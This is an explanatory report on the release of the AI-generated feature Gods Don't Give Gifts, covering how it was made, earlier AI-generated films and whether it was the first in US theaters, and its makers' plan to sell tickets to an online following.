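# The theatrical release and reception of the AI-generated film Gods Don't Give Gifts

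## The film, its makers and how it was made

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science fiction anthology film by Zack London, an artist who publishes online as Gossip Goblin. Every image in it was made with generative AI, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). Such software produces pictures and video from written instructions, usually with some reference images as a guide. London directed the film and wrote it with Jacob Batchelor. The AI company Fable, led by chief executive Edward Saatchi, produced it. The film runs 107 minutes and is rated R, according to AceShowbiz's *Grimes Voices Zayinth Alda in AI-Generated Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). In American theaters, an R rating means that anyone under 17 must be accompanied by a parent or adult guardian.

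The film opened on 4 December 2026 at one Los Angeles theater, the Laemmle NoHo 7 in North Hollywood. Its official site lists a Los Angeles engagement from 4 to 10 December and a wider release on 22 January 2027, according to *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (Takahashi, 2026) had announced on 5 November that the run would begin on 4 December.

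A limited run shows a film in one theater or a handful. A wide release opens it in many theaters across the country at once, so the producer needs exhibitors, the companies that run movie theaters and decide which films to book. The January date is therefore the producer's plan, and the number of screens depends on the exhibitors.

### Four stories and a prophet

London's film is an anthology of four stories, which Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, describes as interconnected. They share a fictional future that London calls the Second Cycle of Humanity, in which people have taken transhumanism so far that humanity looks very different. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to get past the limits of the human body and mind.

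Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) describes one episode as a fight to the death between a man and a mollusk in a metaverse, a shared virtual world. The site's newsroom used AI tools to produce this summary from reports by CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter, so the detail deserves some caution. In another scene, an aristocrat, voiced by the musician Grimes in a cameo, goes to the slums of East Cinder to find a dealer in "dreamspools". Takahashi adds that her uncle invented the Substrate Migration Protocol. In transhumanist writing, the substrate is whatever a mind runs on, so the name suggests moving minds from brains into another medium.

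In a statement that AceShowbiz published, London says he wanted to know what happens to ordinary human appetites once the physical limits around them start to disappear. His characters use strange tools to satisfy very old needs, and their bodies and minds drift apart as they do. There is no apocalypse, and "the world just bumbles onwards" with its markets and technologies all working as intended.

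London's description of the film differs a little from other summaries. Inquisitr describes a declining future Earth headed for extinction, which suggests that the human species is dying out. In London's statement, people on the whole seem to prosper, but their humanity is dying out, "at least as we know it".

London places the four stories within a frame story, in which a character rails against a world of AI. According to Inquisitr, The Hollywood Reporter's writer compared this character to Jeremiah, the biblical prophet who warned Jerusalem of its coming destruction. The film was made with AI and has no photographed images, but it is skeptical of the technology, most clearly in the frame story.

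London told CBS News that the film is fairly critical of technology and that he and his crew were "using AI to kind of critique AI", as Inquisitr quotes him. He told The Hollywood Reporter that the irony was intentional, that he was taking the arguments against AI "to the extreme", and that he was "playfully adding to the noise". These remarks suggest somewhat different aims. A critic of AI whose case London has deliberately exaggerated could express the film's own moral view or make fun of such critics, and his comments allow either reading.

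### London and Fable

London made his name with short science fiction videos, also generated with AI. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, traces London's following to the clips on his YouTube channel. London also has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, according to Inquisitr. The videos are satirical. Camp describes outrageous characters in a dystopia where transhumanism has driven people into dark corners, and says the videos comment throughout on how present-day society deals with its technology. London's first feature covers the same material at greater length.

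In the Hollywood Reporter interview he said he had no wish to hide the use of AI, but complained that once the subject comes up it "sucks all the air out of the room". He also expects most AI work to be very bad, and compared the situation to SoundCloud, where anyone can upload a song and many of the songs are therefore poor. With this comparison he concedes a good deal to people who dismiss AI video as slop, but he also defends himself, since people don't blame the good musicians on SoundCloud for the bad ones.

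Takahashi describes Fable, which some reports call Fable Studios, as an AI storytelling company. Before this film, it undertook an AI restoration of Orson Welles's 1942 film *The Magnificent Ambersons*. The studio, RKO, had cut that film heavily against Welles's wishes and later destroyed the removed footage. Restoring it therefore means recreating the missing scenes, a much more ambitious use of the technology than cleaning up an old print.

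Saatchi told Takahashi that he had worked with London for quite a long time and proposed the feature because the field had "matured". He also said that he held the first AI film festival in 2022, and that he argued then, as he does now, that artistic vision will be the only thing that matters as AI tools become commodities.

If Saatchi is right about that, an AI film company gains little from its software and a great deal from its choice of director, so it makes sense that Fable backed someone who already had a style and a fictional world. But as the producer of an AI film, Saatchi has an interest in saying this. The claim holds only if the tools are good enough that the differences between them no longer matter. A feature is a hard test of that, because viewers who would forgive a lapse in a short clip have to watch this film for 107 minutes.

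### From script to finished shot

The fullest description of the working method comes from a making-of documentary, which Popular AI reports on through an article on the site VFXwire. The documentary is the crew's own account, and they had good reason to stress their labor because people often assume there was none. Still, the sequence of steps is specific enough to be useful.

London and Batchelor began with a script. The crew then prepared visual references, which are pictures that establish what a character, costume or place looks like. These matter more with a video generator than with a camera because the generator makes each clip afresh, and without references a face or a coat can change between shots.

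Next came blocking, the stage and film term for working out where everybody stands, how they move and where the camera goes. Alexandru Mihai, the animation lead, said that before the crew generates a shot, it already knows the camera's position and what the character wants. Directors often tell actors what their characters want, and knowing this helps the crew judge a clip by more than whether it looks good.

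The actors recorded their lines before anyone wrote a prompt, the written instruction given to the generator. In at least one session, Grimes spoke from her home in Los Angeles, London joined from Stockholm, and the editor and sound engineer worked from Romania. Recording first fixes the length, pauses and stresses of each line, and the picture then has to fit them. Conventional animators also match movement to an actor's voice. Popular AI cites Pixar's *Luca*, where animators posed the characters to give an argument its expressions and gestures.

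The crew wrote the prompt and generated the shot only after that, and much of the output was presumably unusable. A mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction could be enough for the crew to reject a version. A Pixar animator who dislikes a glance can move the eyes and leave everything else alone, but in the documentary's account the crew discarded the whole version, including its good parts. This made the work closer to choosing among takes on a film set than to adjusting a drawing, except that an actor can take direction between takes.

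Some of the generated footage still did not fit the recorded voice at the editing stage, so the editor, Razvan Ilinca, recut either the picture or the sound. The voice recording guided the process, but in some places Ilinca trimmed or shifted the performance that audiences hear to fit the footage.

### People, hours and money

London told CBS News that about 31 people worked on the film, and he said the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. He was responding to the idea that "I clicked a button and out came a movie", a phrase Inquisitr quotes from the interview. Camp gives the same headcount and lists a co-writer, voice actors, composers, editors, animators and foley artists, who make sound effects by hand.

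If all 31 people had worked 60 hours a week for 52 weeks, the total would be about 97,000 hours, or some 900 hours per finished minute. The real figure is surely a good deal lower, because voice actors and composers don't normally spend a year on one film, and London may well have meant only a core group when he gave the hours. Even this rough maximum is small compared with the work on a big-studio animated feature, which typically employs several hundred people for several years, but it is still a lot for a process with a reputation for needing little work.

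Camp quotes London as telling CBS News that the technique was "a new form of CGI" (computer-generated imagery) that made possible things which would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way". The remark gives little indication of what this film cost, and neither Popular AI's account of 29 November nor Camp's of 6 December gives a budget.

Neither of them names the AI tools. The choice of video model affects how long a single shot can run and how closely a character matches the reference pictures. It also determines whose footage was in the training data, which is why many working filmmakers object to these systems.

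### What "fully AI-generated" covers

In a fully AI-generated film, every image comes from generative AI, though people may still have supplied the script, voices, music and editing. The word "fully" distinguishes these films from the much larger number of productions that use some AI. Cheng notes that studios increasingly use the technology for special effects and in pre- and post-production. Those films still involve a shoot, which London's did not.

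The sound, unlike the images, is mostly human work. Human actors, including Ben Kersley, Sam Dale and Victor Tapia, perform all the voices. Popular AI also names the foley artist, Marian Balan, and London says that people made the music. The filmmakers have said that Grimes's vocal performance is not AI-generated, which rules out a voice clone, a system that can speak new lines in a person's voice. Popular AI makes clear that generative AI supplied the face and movement on the screen, so nobody needed to film Grimes for what Inquisitr calls her "brief physical appearance".

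This mixture explains how Saatchi can describe the film to theater owners as "human-made" while news reports call it fully AI. He is referring to the narrative and the team, while reporters are referring to the images. Both descriptions are accurate as far as they go, but they are also convenient, because a producer needs bookings and reporters need headlines.

London's comparison with CGI holds in part, since in both cases people decide what they want to see and a computer produces the image. But a CGI artist builds the figure and sets its motion, so a raised hand is at a certain height because somebody put it there or wrote the rules that did. With a generated shot, the crew specifies some of what happens and the model fills in the rest, so the comparison seems to understate the model's role. Steven Zeitchik, who edits technology coverage at The Hollywood Reporter, told CBS News, as quoted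 by Inquisitr, that filmmaking was moving from a human wielding the tool toward "the machine driving the train". That seems too strong for this film, if the documentary is a fair guide, since the crew planned each shot and rejected the ones that went wrong.

The two descriptions conflict over movement. In one scene, Grimes's aristocrat finishes with the dealer and turns to go. Grimes delivered the character's last line herself. Someone on the crew presumably decided that the character should turn, and someone accepted the version in which she does. Popular AI found little in the credits or the documentary to show who shaped the turn itself. In November, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, ruled that the film was not animation, basing its decision on whether movement like this is created by human means.

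## Earlier AI-generated films and the claim to be first

Most reports on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* call it a first of some kind, but they disagree on which. On 5 November 2026 Takahashi called it "the first AI film to come to theaters", and on the same day the headline of Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026) limited the claim to American theaters. Both claims are wrong as stated, because people had already bought tickets for AI-generated features in Los Angeles, New York and China. Narrower claims are easier to defend, depending on how one counts those earlier showings.

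### Before 2026

Hooroo Jackson describes *Window Seat*, which he made in 2023 for $100, as the first fully AI feature, and *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, a 2024 film that cost $405 and went to Amazon Prime, as the first fully AI animated feature. Both claims appear in WBOC's *The first completely AI photoreal live-action passing feature film*, a press release for a later Jackson film that is also billed as a first, for its randomized ending. The dates come from Jackson himself, but they conflict with the claims of companies that announced the first AI feature years later.

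*Our T2 Remake*, an AI-generated parody of *Terminator 2*, premiered on 6 March 2024 at Landmark's Nuart Theatre in Los Angeles. Fifty artists made the film and used the story to comment on present-day AI, according to JoBlo's *An entirely AI-generated Terminator 2 remake crafted by 50 artists* (2024). The organizers sold tickets to the premiere for $18 each. On their event page, AI LA Events' *Our T2 Remake*, they billed it as "one of the first feature-length films generated entirely in Ai".

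The electronics maker TCL also held a premiere in a Los Angeles theater, the Chinese Theater in Hollywood. 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of the First Commercially Streaming AI-Generated Movies* describes the event. TCL had made the movies for people to watch at home on its streaming service.

### *Thanksgiving Day* and AMC's refusal

In February 2026, *Thanksgiving Day*, a short film by the Kazakhstani filmmaker Igor Alferov, came close to reaching a much larger American audience. Alferov used Google's Gemini and the image generator Nano Banana Pro to make it. The film follows a bear and his platypus assistant in a spaceship that looks like a dumpster. Officials fine them until they are broke and starving, then a turkey arrives with a food delivery and the two sit down to a roast dinner. The short won the first Frame Forward AI Animated Film Festival, whose top prize included a national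 theatrical run, according to No Film School's *AMC Just Pulled an AI Short Film from Screens After Backlash*.

Screenvision Media, which manages the pre-show for several American chains, had arranged for the short to play there, among the advertising and other items shown before the trailers. PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026) reports that when word got out online, people directed their anger at AMC Theatres. AMC told The Hollywood Reporter that it had no part in the initiative, that Screenvision's pre-show ran in fewer than 30 percent of its American locations, and that its theaters would not participate. Joel Roodman, who heads the company behind the festival, conceded that the chains "may be prudent" and promised to bring new films to his own venues, starting in New York.

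AMC's decision is weak evidence that it would refuse AI films in general, because the case was unusual. The short would have played to people who had paid to see something else, and AMC lost little by declining an item it had not programmed. The plan also became public before the short was due to play, so the protesters were objecting to the plan rather than to a screening. A feature is different because people choose to buy a ticket for it, and four months later an AMC theater in New York showed an AI-generated one as a venue for the Tribeca Festival.

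### *Hell Grind* in Cannes

On 21 May 2026 the AI company Higgsfield premiered *Hell Grind* at an industry event that third parties had organized in the city of Cannes. The film is a 95-minute fantasy about four street thieves, one of whom must be rescued from the underworld. Aitore Zholdaskali directed it and wrote it with Adilkhan Yerzhanov. Several newsrooms, including The Wall Street Journal and Screen Daily, mistakenly reported that the film was debuting at the Cannes Film Festival. The A.V. Club reported that a festival spokesperson had told Futurism the film was not part of the official program. According to Ruimy (2026), in *‘Hell Grind’*, the film later got into the market, the trade fair alongside the festival where producers look for buyers.

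John Bleasdale, who received an invitation, calls this an old publicist's trick in The New World's *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*. The publicist holds an event in town during the festival, announces a Cannes debut and hopes reporters will repeat it. Bleasdale adds that Higgsfield is a software company with a $1.4 billion valuation to support. He reads the film as a very long advertisement, which only has to be cheap and good enough.

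The company's founder, Alex Mashrabov, wrote that 15 directors, cinematographers and editors made *Hell Grind* in 14 days for under $500,000. The Journal, quoted by The A.V. Club, reported that each prompt ran to about 3,000 words and produced some 15 seconds of footage, and that the first 25 minutes of the film took 16,181 generations to produce 253 shots. That is about 64 generations per shot, or some 67 hours of footage in total.

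Mashrabov added that a comparable production would traditionally cost about $50 million. This is much harder to accept, because it assumes that the result could pass for a $50 million film, and the people who saw it did not think so. Chris Bumbray, JoBlo's editor-in-chief, attended an invitation-only screening and reviewed the film in *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026). He credited the filmmakers with keeping the characters' designs fairly consistent, although one character gains and then loses a British accent. But he found the film tedious and worse than even the weakest films that people make, with a jittery frame rate, eyes that looked wrong and action that had no weight. Ed Potton of The Times told Bleasdale that it was bad but better than Nicolas Winding Refn's *Her Private Hell*.

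Bumbray criticized the screenplay most harshly, apparently the one part that AI had not generated. He thought the dialogue was painfully awkward and full of American slang from writers without a strong command of English, and he suspected that they had relied on AI to write or translate it. *Hell Grind* partly fits Saatchi's argument about artistic vision, since better software would not have fixed the script. But Bumbray's complaints about the images suggest that the tools still mattered a good deal in May 2026.

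### *Dreams of Violets* at Tribeca

Three weeks later, a major festival, Tribeca, screened the AI feature *Dreams of Violets* at an AMC theater in New York on 10 June 2026, with tickets on sale to the public. The film runs about 75 minutes and dramatizes the killing of protesters in Iran that January. Soldiers hunt a small group of strangers hiding in an alley, while a boy in a wheelchair watches from a window above. Its director, Ash Koosha, left Iran in 2009. He generated every image and made much of the dialogue by altering recordings of his own voice.

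Koosha's company said the film cost under $2,000 and took two months to make, in Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026). The sum evidently leaves out labor. Koosha worked at night around a day job, his brother Pooya handled the post-production, and the two relied on techniques they had already developed. A producer who had to pay for all this would spend far more, so the figure is a poor basis for the forecast by Tom Rogers, the company's executive chairman, that the same methods could cut the cost of a $200 million Hollywood film to nearly nothing.

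Fountain 0 also announced the first "live-action" feature generated entirely by AI that a major festival had accepted. The term is odd for a film made without a camera, and presumably means that the images look photographic. The "live-action" qualifier may be necessary because the Berlin film festival had already shown Cao Yiwen's *What's Next?*, which Reverse Shot's *Recombinatory Hallucinations* describes as made entirely of generated images.

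Reviewers easily distinguished the film from an independent film with human writers, directors and actors, although the company had called it indistinguishable from one. TheWrap's critic found the movement stiff, the faces generic and the dialogue muddy, but thought the dreamlike quality of generated images sometimes suited memories of trauma. The critic also saw some value in a method that lets filmmakers get around censorship. Rotten Tomatoes' page for *Dreams of Violets* (2026) quotes Owen Gleiberman's review in Variety, which called the film "mostly a bust" as a movie but "something more" as an AI showreel.

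The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* was far more hostile. Its critic listed moving walls, seeds that shifted on a loaf of bread and repeated scenes, but objected mainly on moral grounds. Koosha had presumably built invented executions out of footage of real ones, and the critic thought this reduced the victims to anonymous video game figures. More accurate software would not resolve this objection and might strengthen it. The objection applies much less to London's film, which features a mollusk and a metaverse.

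In August Higgsfield finished *The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute action comedy with licensed celebrity likenesses, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026). It took four weeks and cost $2 million, half of which went on tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. The cost per minute was more than three times that of the company's earlier *Hell Grind*. Koosha turned to an AI version of the *Odyssey*, timed to coincide with Christopher Nolan's film of the same story. Fstoppers reports that responses to the teaser included "rancid slop" and cruder insults.

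### *Sanxingdui: Future Past* in China

The largest commercial test of a fully AI-generated feature before December was in China, where Bona Film Group released *Sanxingdui: Future Past* on 23 October 2026. The 100-minute science fiction film is about an archaeologist who must save a future world that AI has enslaved. Yue Ming wrote and directed it, using a Chinese video generator called Vidu. Bona said nearly 100 people worked on it for more than two years, at a cost of over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). According to the AFP report in The New Indian Express, *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026), the voices are AI-generated as well as the images, so it went further than London's film in that respect.

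Chinese theaters scheduled more than 10,000 screenings of the film for its opening day, with tickets at 20 to 90 yuan. By Monday, its fourth day, it had earned about 1.21 million yuan ($181,000), according to Lang (2026) in *China’s First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office*. Even if all of that had come from the opening day, it would average about 121 yuan per screening, or six tickets at the lowest price.

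It did not recover, and its total after 11 days was about 1.68 million yuan ($253,000), according to a Chinese box office dashboard cited by Lang (2026) in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*. After three weeks the total was around 1.8 million yuan ($270,000), according to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026). This is less than a fifth of the cost Bona gave, and theaters keep part of every ticket sale.

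Chinese viewers were already familiar with AI video. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) cites figures from the magazine Caixin showing that Chinese companies released about 120,000 microdramas (very short serials for phones) in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95 percent of them AI-generated. Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the public accepts AI in short pieces but is highly skeptical of it in major features. He doubted that people would go to a theater for an AI film unless it matched the quality of *Avatar* or the Chinese animated hit *Nezha 2*. Iris Yang, who saw *Sanxingdui* at a free preview, expressed a similar view to AFP and would not have paid for a ticket.

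Michael Berry, a University of California professor whom TechSpot cites, offers an explanation that is less hopeful for producers. He suggests that audiences may have come to regard AI video as low-value entertainment to watch casually on a phone. A good enough film would solve the problem if Rosen is right, but improvement will help less if Berry is right, because people will have decided what the film is worth before they see it.

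One failure can't settle this, because TechSpot thought the story disjointed, which would hurt any film, and Chinese box office revenue over the first ten months of 2026 was down 30 percent from the year before. Lang also warns against drawing a universal rule and points to *Niu Lai*, a very low-budget animated feature by a director and his mother. It took in about $1,150 in its first ten days in August. Then clips of its crude animation spread online, people went to see it together for fun, and it made nearly $10 million. Poor images evidently don't rule out a hit, at least when audiences like the people who made them. Lang reports that Bona has another AI science fiction feature in production and a mythology project in development.

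### Testing the claim

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is the first film of its kind in American theaters only if no earlier film meets all four of these conditions: it is feature-length, AI generated every image, the public could pay to see it, and it was shown in a US theater. The Academy counts anything over 40 minutes as a feature.

| Film and date | Feature length | Every image generated | Paid public showing | US theater |
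|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our T2 Remake*, March 2024 | Yes, as billed | Yes, as billed | Yes, a premiere | Yes |
| *Thanksgiving Day*, February 2026 | No | Yes | No, planned for the pre-show | AMC declined |
| *Hell Grind*, May 2026 | Yes, 95 minutes | Yes | No, by invitation | No, France |
| *Dreams of Violets*, June 2026 | Yes, about 75 minutes | Yes | Yes, at a festival | Yes |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, October 2026 | Yes, 100 minutes | Yes | Yes, a wide release | No, China |
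| *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, December 2026 | Yes, 107 minutes | Yes | Yes, a one-week run | Yes |

Two earlier films therefore pass this test. The evidence for *Our T2 Remake* is its organizers' description, and one could doubt that 50 artists using early-2024 tools generated every frame with AI. The evidence for *Dreams of Violets* is stronger because reviewers watched it and described it as fully AI-generated.

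The claim to be first holds only if special events don't count as releases. AI LA Events sold tickets to *Our T2 Remake* and Tribeca sold tickets to *Dreams of Violets*, but both were special events. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has a week of showings at the Laemmle, which is closer to what people usually mean by a film being in theaters. On the evidence available by 6 December 2026, it is the first fully AI-generated feature to have such a run in the United States.

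News organizations have mostly relied on the word "major" instead. CBS News reported the "first-ever major theatrical release of a fully AI feature". It did not limit the claim to the United States, so *Sanxingdui*, which had 10,000 screenings six weeks earlier, is a counterexample unless readers assume that limit. The Hollywood Reporter, according to Inquisitr, more carefully described the film as the first major fully AI-generated feature released in US theaters, "as far as anyone can tell". The headline omitted both "major" and the hedge, calling the film the "First Fully AI Movie In Theaters".

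The word "major" excludes one-off premieres and festival screenings, but it overstates the December engagement, a one-week run in one theater that meets the Academy's minimum conditions for Oscar entry. The wide release in January would justify the claim if enough exhibitors take the film and no other AI feature gets a wide release first. *Critterz*, a cartoon meant to show off OpenAI's video generator Sora, was supposed to premiere at Cannes in May 2026, but OpenAI shut Sora down and the producers had to look for another AI partner. According to Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026), they now plan to release it in the first quarter of 2027.

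## The plan to turn an online following into ticket sales

London and Fable hope that people who watch Gossip Goblin for free will pay to see the film in January. Their model is *Iron Lung*, a low-budget horror film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach, known as Markiplier, released in more than 3,000 theaters in January 2026 without a studio. It made a lot of money, but Fischbach had a far larger audience than London has, and his fans did much of the persuading that got theaters to show it.

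### The campaign of October and November

London released the first trailer in October. In *Gods Don't Give Gifts to nowe science fiction, za które odpowiada AI*, published on the Polish site gram.pl on 12 October, Krajewski (2026) wrote that the film had become more popular since the trailer came out. He also reported a possible Oscar bid, which he expected to be difficult.

By early November the trailer was playing in theaters too. Saatchi, the film's producer, told Takahashi that it had 16 million views across platforms and was one of the year's five most viewed trailers on the X account of Fandango, a ticket seller. Some of those viewers presumably disliked it. Stereogum's writer called the trailer "utterly incomprehensible" and said it made him want to lie down.

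News that Grimes had joined the cast followed on 5 November. Cheng and Takahashi both published it at 9 a.m. Los Angeles time, so the film's publicists had probably briefed several outlets in advance. London said in a statement that his team had created the character for her. According to mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026), he had approached her through mutual acquaintances, and this is her first appearance in a film.

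According to Takahashi, Grimes has more than four billion views and streams, about four times the number of views Saatchi claims for London. She is a vocal advocate of AI, so she probably appeals most to people who already like the technology.

Grimes's name got the film into the music press, but the coverage was not friendly. Stereogum opened its report by saying that "various moneyed interests" still believed people wanted to watch AI-generated movies, despite overwhelming evidence to the contrary. It nevertheless embedded the trailer and a clip of her scene, and mxdwn Movies based its report on Stereogum's. Coverage like this can bring a campaign a lot of attention, but it will make few readers want to buy a ticket.

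The Oscar bid gave reporters another reason to write about the film. Stereogum reported on 5 November that London was submitting it for best animated film. The Academy rejected the submission later that month.

### Who distributes the film

A distributor persuades theaters to book a film, advertises it and collects the filmmakers' share of the ticket money. Stereogum reports that London is distributing *Gods Don't Give Gifts* independently. But Saatchi has used "we" when describing the pitch to theaters, so Fable seems to be handling at least part of the job.

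Neither Stereogum nor mxdwn Movies reports who is paying for the marketing. Without an outside distributor, the cost presumably falls on London, Fable or Fable's investors. Filmmakers who distribute their own work avoid a distributor's fee, but they must pay for advertising upfront and lose that money if the film fails. Studios routinely spend tens of millions of dollars advertising a wide release. A director can advertise to his channel's existing viewers for almost nothing, which is the main commercial argument for London's plan.

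### *Iron Lung*, *Obsession* and *Backrooms*

Takahashi describes the distribution strategy as inspired by *Iron Lung*. According to Inquisitr, Saatchi made the same comparison when speaking to The Hollywood Reporter and supported it by saying that "Zack has over a billion views". Cheng names two more directors who came from YouTube and had surprise hits in 2026: Curry Barker with *Obsession* and Kane Parsons with *Backrooms*.

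The financial figures below come from two pages of the box office database The Numbers, *Iron Lung (2026)* and *Obsession (2026)*. "Domestic" means the United States and Canada, and the per-theater average is a film's takings over a period divided by the number of theaters showing it.

| | *Iron Lung* | *Obsession* |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Mark Fischbach | Curry Barker |
| Online following | Tens of millions of YouTube subscribers | More than 1.2 million across platforms |
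| Production budget | $3 million | $1 million |
| Domestic distributor | Markiplier Studios, his own company | Focus Features |
| Domestic opening | 30 January 2026 | 15 May 2026 |
| Theaters at opening | 3,015 | 2,615 |
| Opening weekend | $18.2 million | $17.2 million |
| Per-theater average, opening weekend | $6,033 | $6,576 |
| Domestic total | $41.1 million | $263.5 million |
| Worldwide total | $51.2 million | About $521 million |

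Fischbach disputes the $3 million budget and has put the cost at $4 million to $5 million. Even at $5 million, *Iron Lung* grossed ten times its cost, before theaters took their share.

*Iron Lung* opened in second place, behind Sam Raimi's studio horror film *Send Help*. In TCU Schieffer College's *Schieffer Faculty Expert Breaks Down Iron Lung’s Box Office Disruption*, the film scholar Anne Major wrongly credits it with beating *Send Help* that weekend. Boxoffice Pro (2026) put the *Send Help* opening at an estimated $20 million from 3,475 locations, or $5,755 per location. But Fischbach's film sold more tickets in the average theater, and theater owners would have noticed that.

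Parsons based *Backrooms* on his own viral web series, and the independent studio A24 released it at the end of May. It had grossed $262.3 million worldwide by its third weekend, according to a 15 June report in Fortune (2026). An earlier Fortune (2026) report on the film's opening weekend quotes Paul Dergarabedian of the data company Comscore as saying that everyone in Hollywood was asking what could bring people back to theaters, "and this may be it".

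### What the followings contributed

*Iron Lung* earned 44 percent of its domestic total in its first weekend, and its takings fell by 63 percent in the second. This tends to happen when a film has a devoted following, because the fans all go at the start. The film was still very profitable.

*Obsession*, by contrast, made only 6.5 percent of its domestic total in its opening weekend, and in its fifth weekend, in mid-June, it took $19 million, more than in its first. Barker's followers can't account for this, because at $12 a ticket the opening weekend alone represents about 1.4 million admissions, more than his entire following. His online work may well have helped him get the film made and noticed, but most of the audience must have come because of advertising, reviews and friends' recommendations.

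*Obsession* is therefore weak evidence that the plan to sell tickets to followers would work. It is better evidence that a low-budget film by an internet director can find a huge audience if people like it. London would need good word of mouth to do the same, and that depends little on how many followers he has.

### Where the comparison holds

London and Fischbach each directed a first theatrical feature, helped write it and released it without a studio. Both films are bleak, R-rated science fiction, and Variety, quoted in Stereogum, calls the world of London's film "horror-tinged". Horror suits this kind of release because it can attract an audience without stars or a large budget, and all three hits are horror films.

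London's release schedule also resembles Fischbach's. Fischbach opened advance ticket sales on 5 December 2025 for a release at the end of January. London opened his film in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, seven weeks before its wide release.

London's feature also continues the kind of story his followers know from his clips. Parsons similarly expanded his web series, and Fischbach adapted a video game he had played on his channel. Inquisitr names Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and Elon Musk as fans of London.

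### Where it fails

Fischbach plays the lead in *Iron Lung*, so viewers who had spent years watching him play games and talk to them could watch him for two hours on a large screen. London's clips star AI-generated characters, so his followers are presumably attached to a fictional world and a style of joke rather than to a performer. Some people will pay to see more of that. Grimes is a known personality, but she appears in the film only in a cameo.

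Fischbach's fans had also followed him off YouTube before. Major points to *The Edge of Sleep*, a series he co-produced in 2024, which reached Amazon Prime's top ten. She says he is known as an independent creator who can build big audiences without studio support. London spent most of his career in tech, according to mxdwn Movies, and this is his first feature, so nobody yet knows how many of his followers will watch one, let alone pay for it.

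*Obsession* and *Backrooms* had studios behind them. Fortune reports that Focus paid $15 million for *Obsession*, which cost less than $1 million to make. A studio that has spent that much has a strong reason to advertise heavily, and it has long-standing relationships with the theater chains. London has neither advantage, and *Iron Lung* was the only one of the three hits to succeed without them.

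All three are live-action films, and none used a method that many people dislike on principle. Cheng writes that critics dismiss most AI content as slop and that younger audiences strongly resist even the idea of AI-generated movies. This is a serious problem for a plan built on YouTube and Instagram, where much of the audience is young. London's followers don't mind, since they chose to follow an AI artist, but the friends they might bring along could. Parsons has criticized generative AI and says he has no interest in using it, so some admirers of *Backrooms* may be among the hardest to persuade.

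The choice of examples also favors the plan, because Saatchi and Cheng both name successes, which can't show how often YouTubers' films fail. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* in China is a closer match in method, and it failed despite more than 10,000 screenings on its first day. But as far as the reports show, its director had no comparable online following, so it isn't a fair test of London's plan either.

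### From followers to tickets

A simple calculation shows how much the plan depends on the share of followers who buy. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose that 1 percent of London's 1.5 million Instagram followers each buy one ticket at $12:

- 1,500,000 × 0.01 = 15,000 tickets
- 15,000 × $12 = $180,000
- $180,000 ÷ 1,000 theaters = $180 per theater

That is 15 tickets in each theater for the entire run. *Iron Lung* averaged $6,033 per theater in its first weekend, or about 500 tickets at the same price. By its fourth weekend the average had fallen to $703, and more than two-thirds of the theaters showing it that weekend had dropped it by the next. For London's film to take even $700 per theater in 1,000 theaters, nearly 4 percent of his followers would have to buy a ticket.

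If all 1.5 million of London's followers bought a ticket, the film would make $18 million, slightly less than *Iron Lung* made in its first three days. Fischbach needed only a small fraction of his subscribers to reach that figure.

The example leaves out friends whom followers might bring, London's YouTube viewers who don't use Instagram, and Grimes's fans. If each of the 15,000 buyers brought one other person, the average per theater would double to $360. London could also book fewer theaters. If the same 15,000 buyers all lived near 50 theaters, sales would average a respectable $3,600 per theater. A smaller release in large cities would fit his audience better than a release in 1,000 theaters, unless the film attracts many people who don't follow him.

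Saatchi's figure of a billion views is a poor guide to ticket sales because platforms count plays rather than people. They often count a play after only a few seconds, and they count again when the same person repeats the clip or watches another. A fan who has seen 100 clips twice accounts for 200 views and would probably buy one ticket. A billion views is about 670 for each of the account's 1.5 million followers. Some of those are repeat views by fans, and many must come from people who saw a clip in passing and never followed the account. The trailer's 16 million views have the same weakness, although a person who watches a trailer has at least learned that the film exists.

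The January date for London's film covers only the United States, which reduces the number further because followers abroad won't be able to buy tickets. Most Instagram users live outside the United States, though London's American share may well be higher than average because he makes his clips in English. If half of his followers live abroad, the $180 per theater in the example falls to $90. Fischbach dealt with this by opening in Britain, Australia, Germany and several other countries within a day of the American release, and about a fifth of his takings came from outside the domestic market.

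### The pitch to exhibitors

The film can sell tickets to these buyers only if theaters book it, and theaters have reason to be wary. An empty showing takes up a screen that another film could have used, and AMC had already faced public anger in February over an AI short that it hadn't programmed itself.

Saatchi told The Hollywood Reporter that the first phase was to make exhibitors comfortable, according to Inquisitr. He said the team is "calling it animation" because that feels more natural to theaters. The team also tells exhibitors that people wrote the narrative and a human crew made the film.

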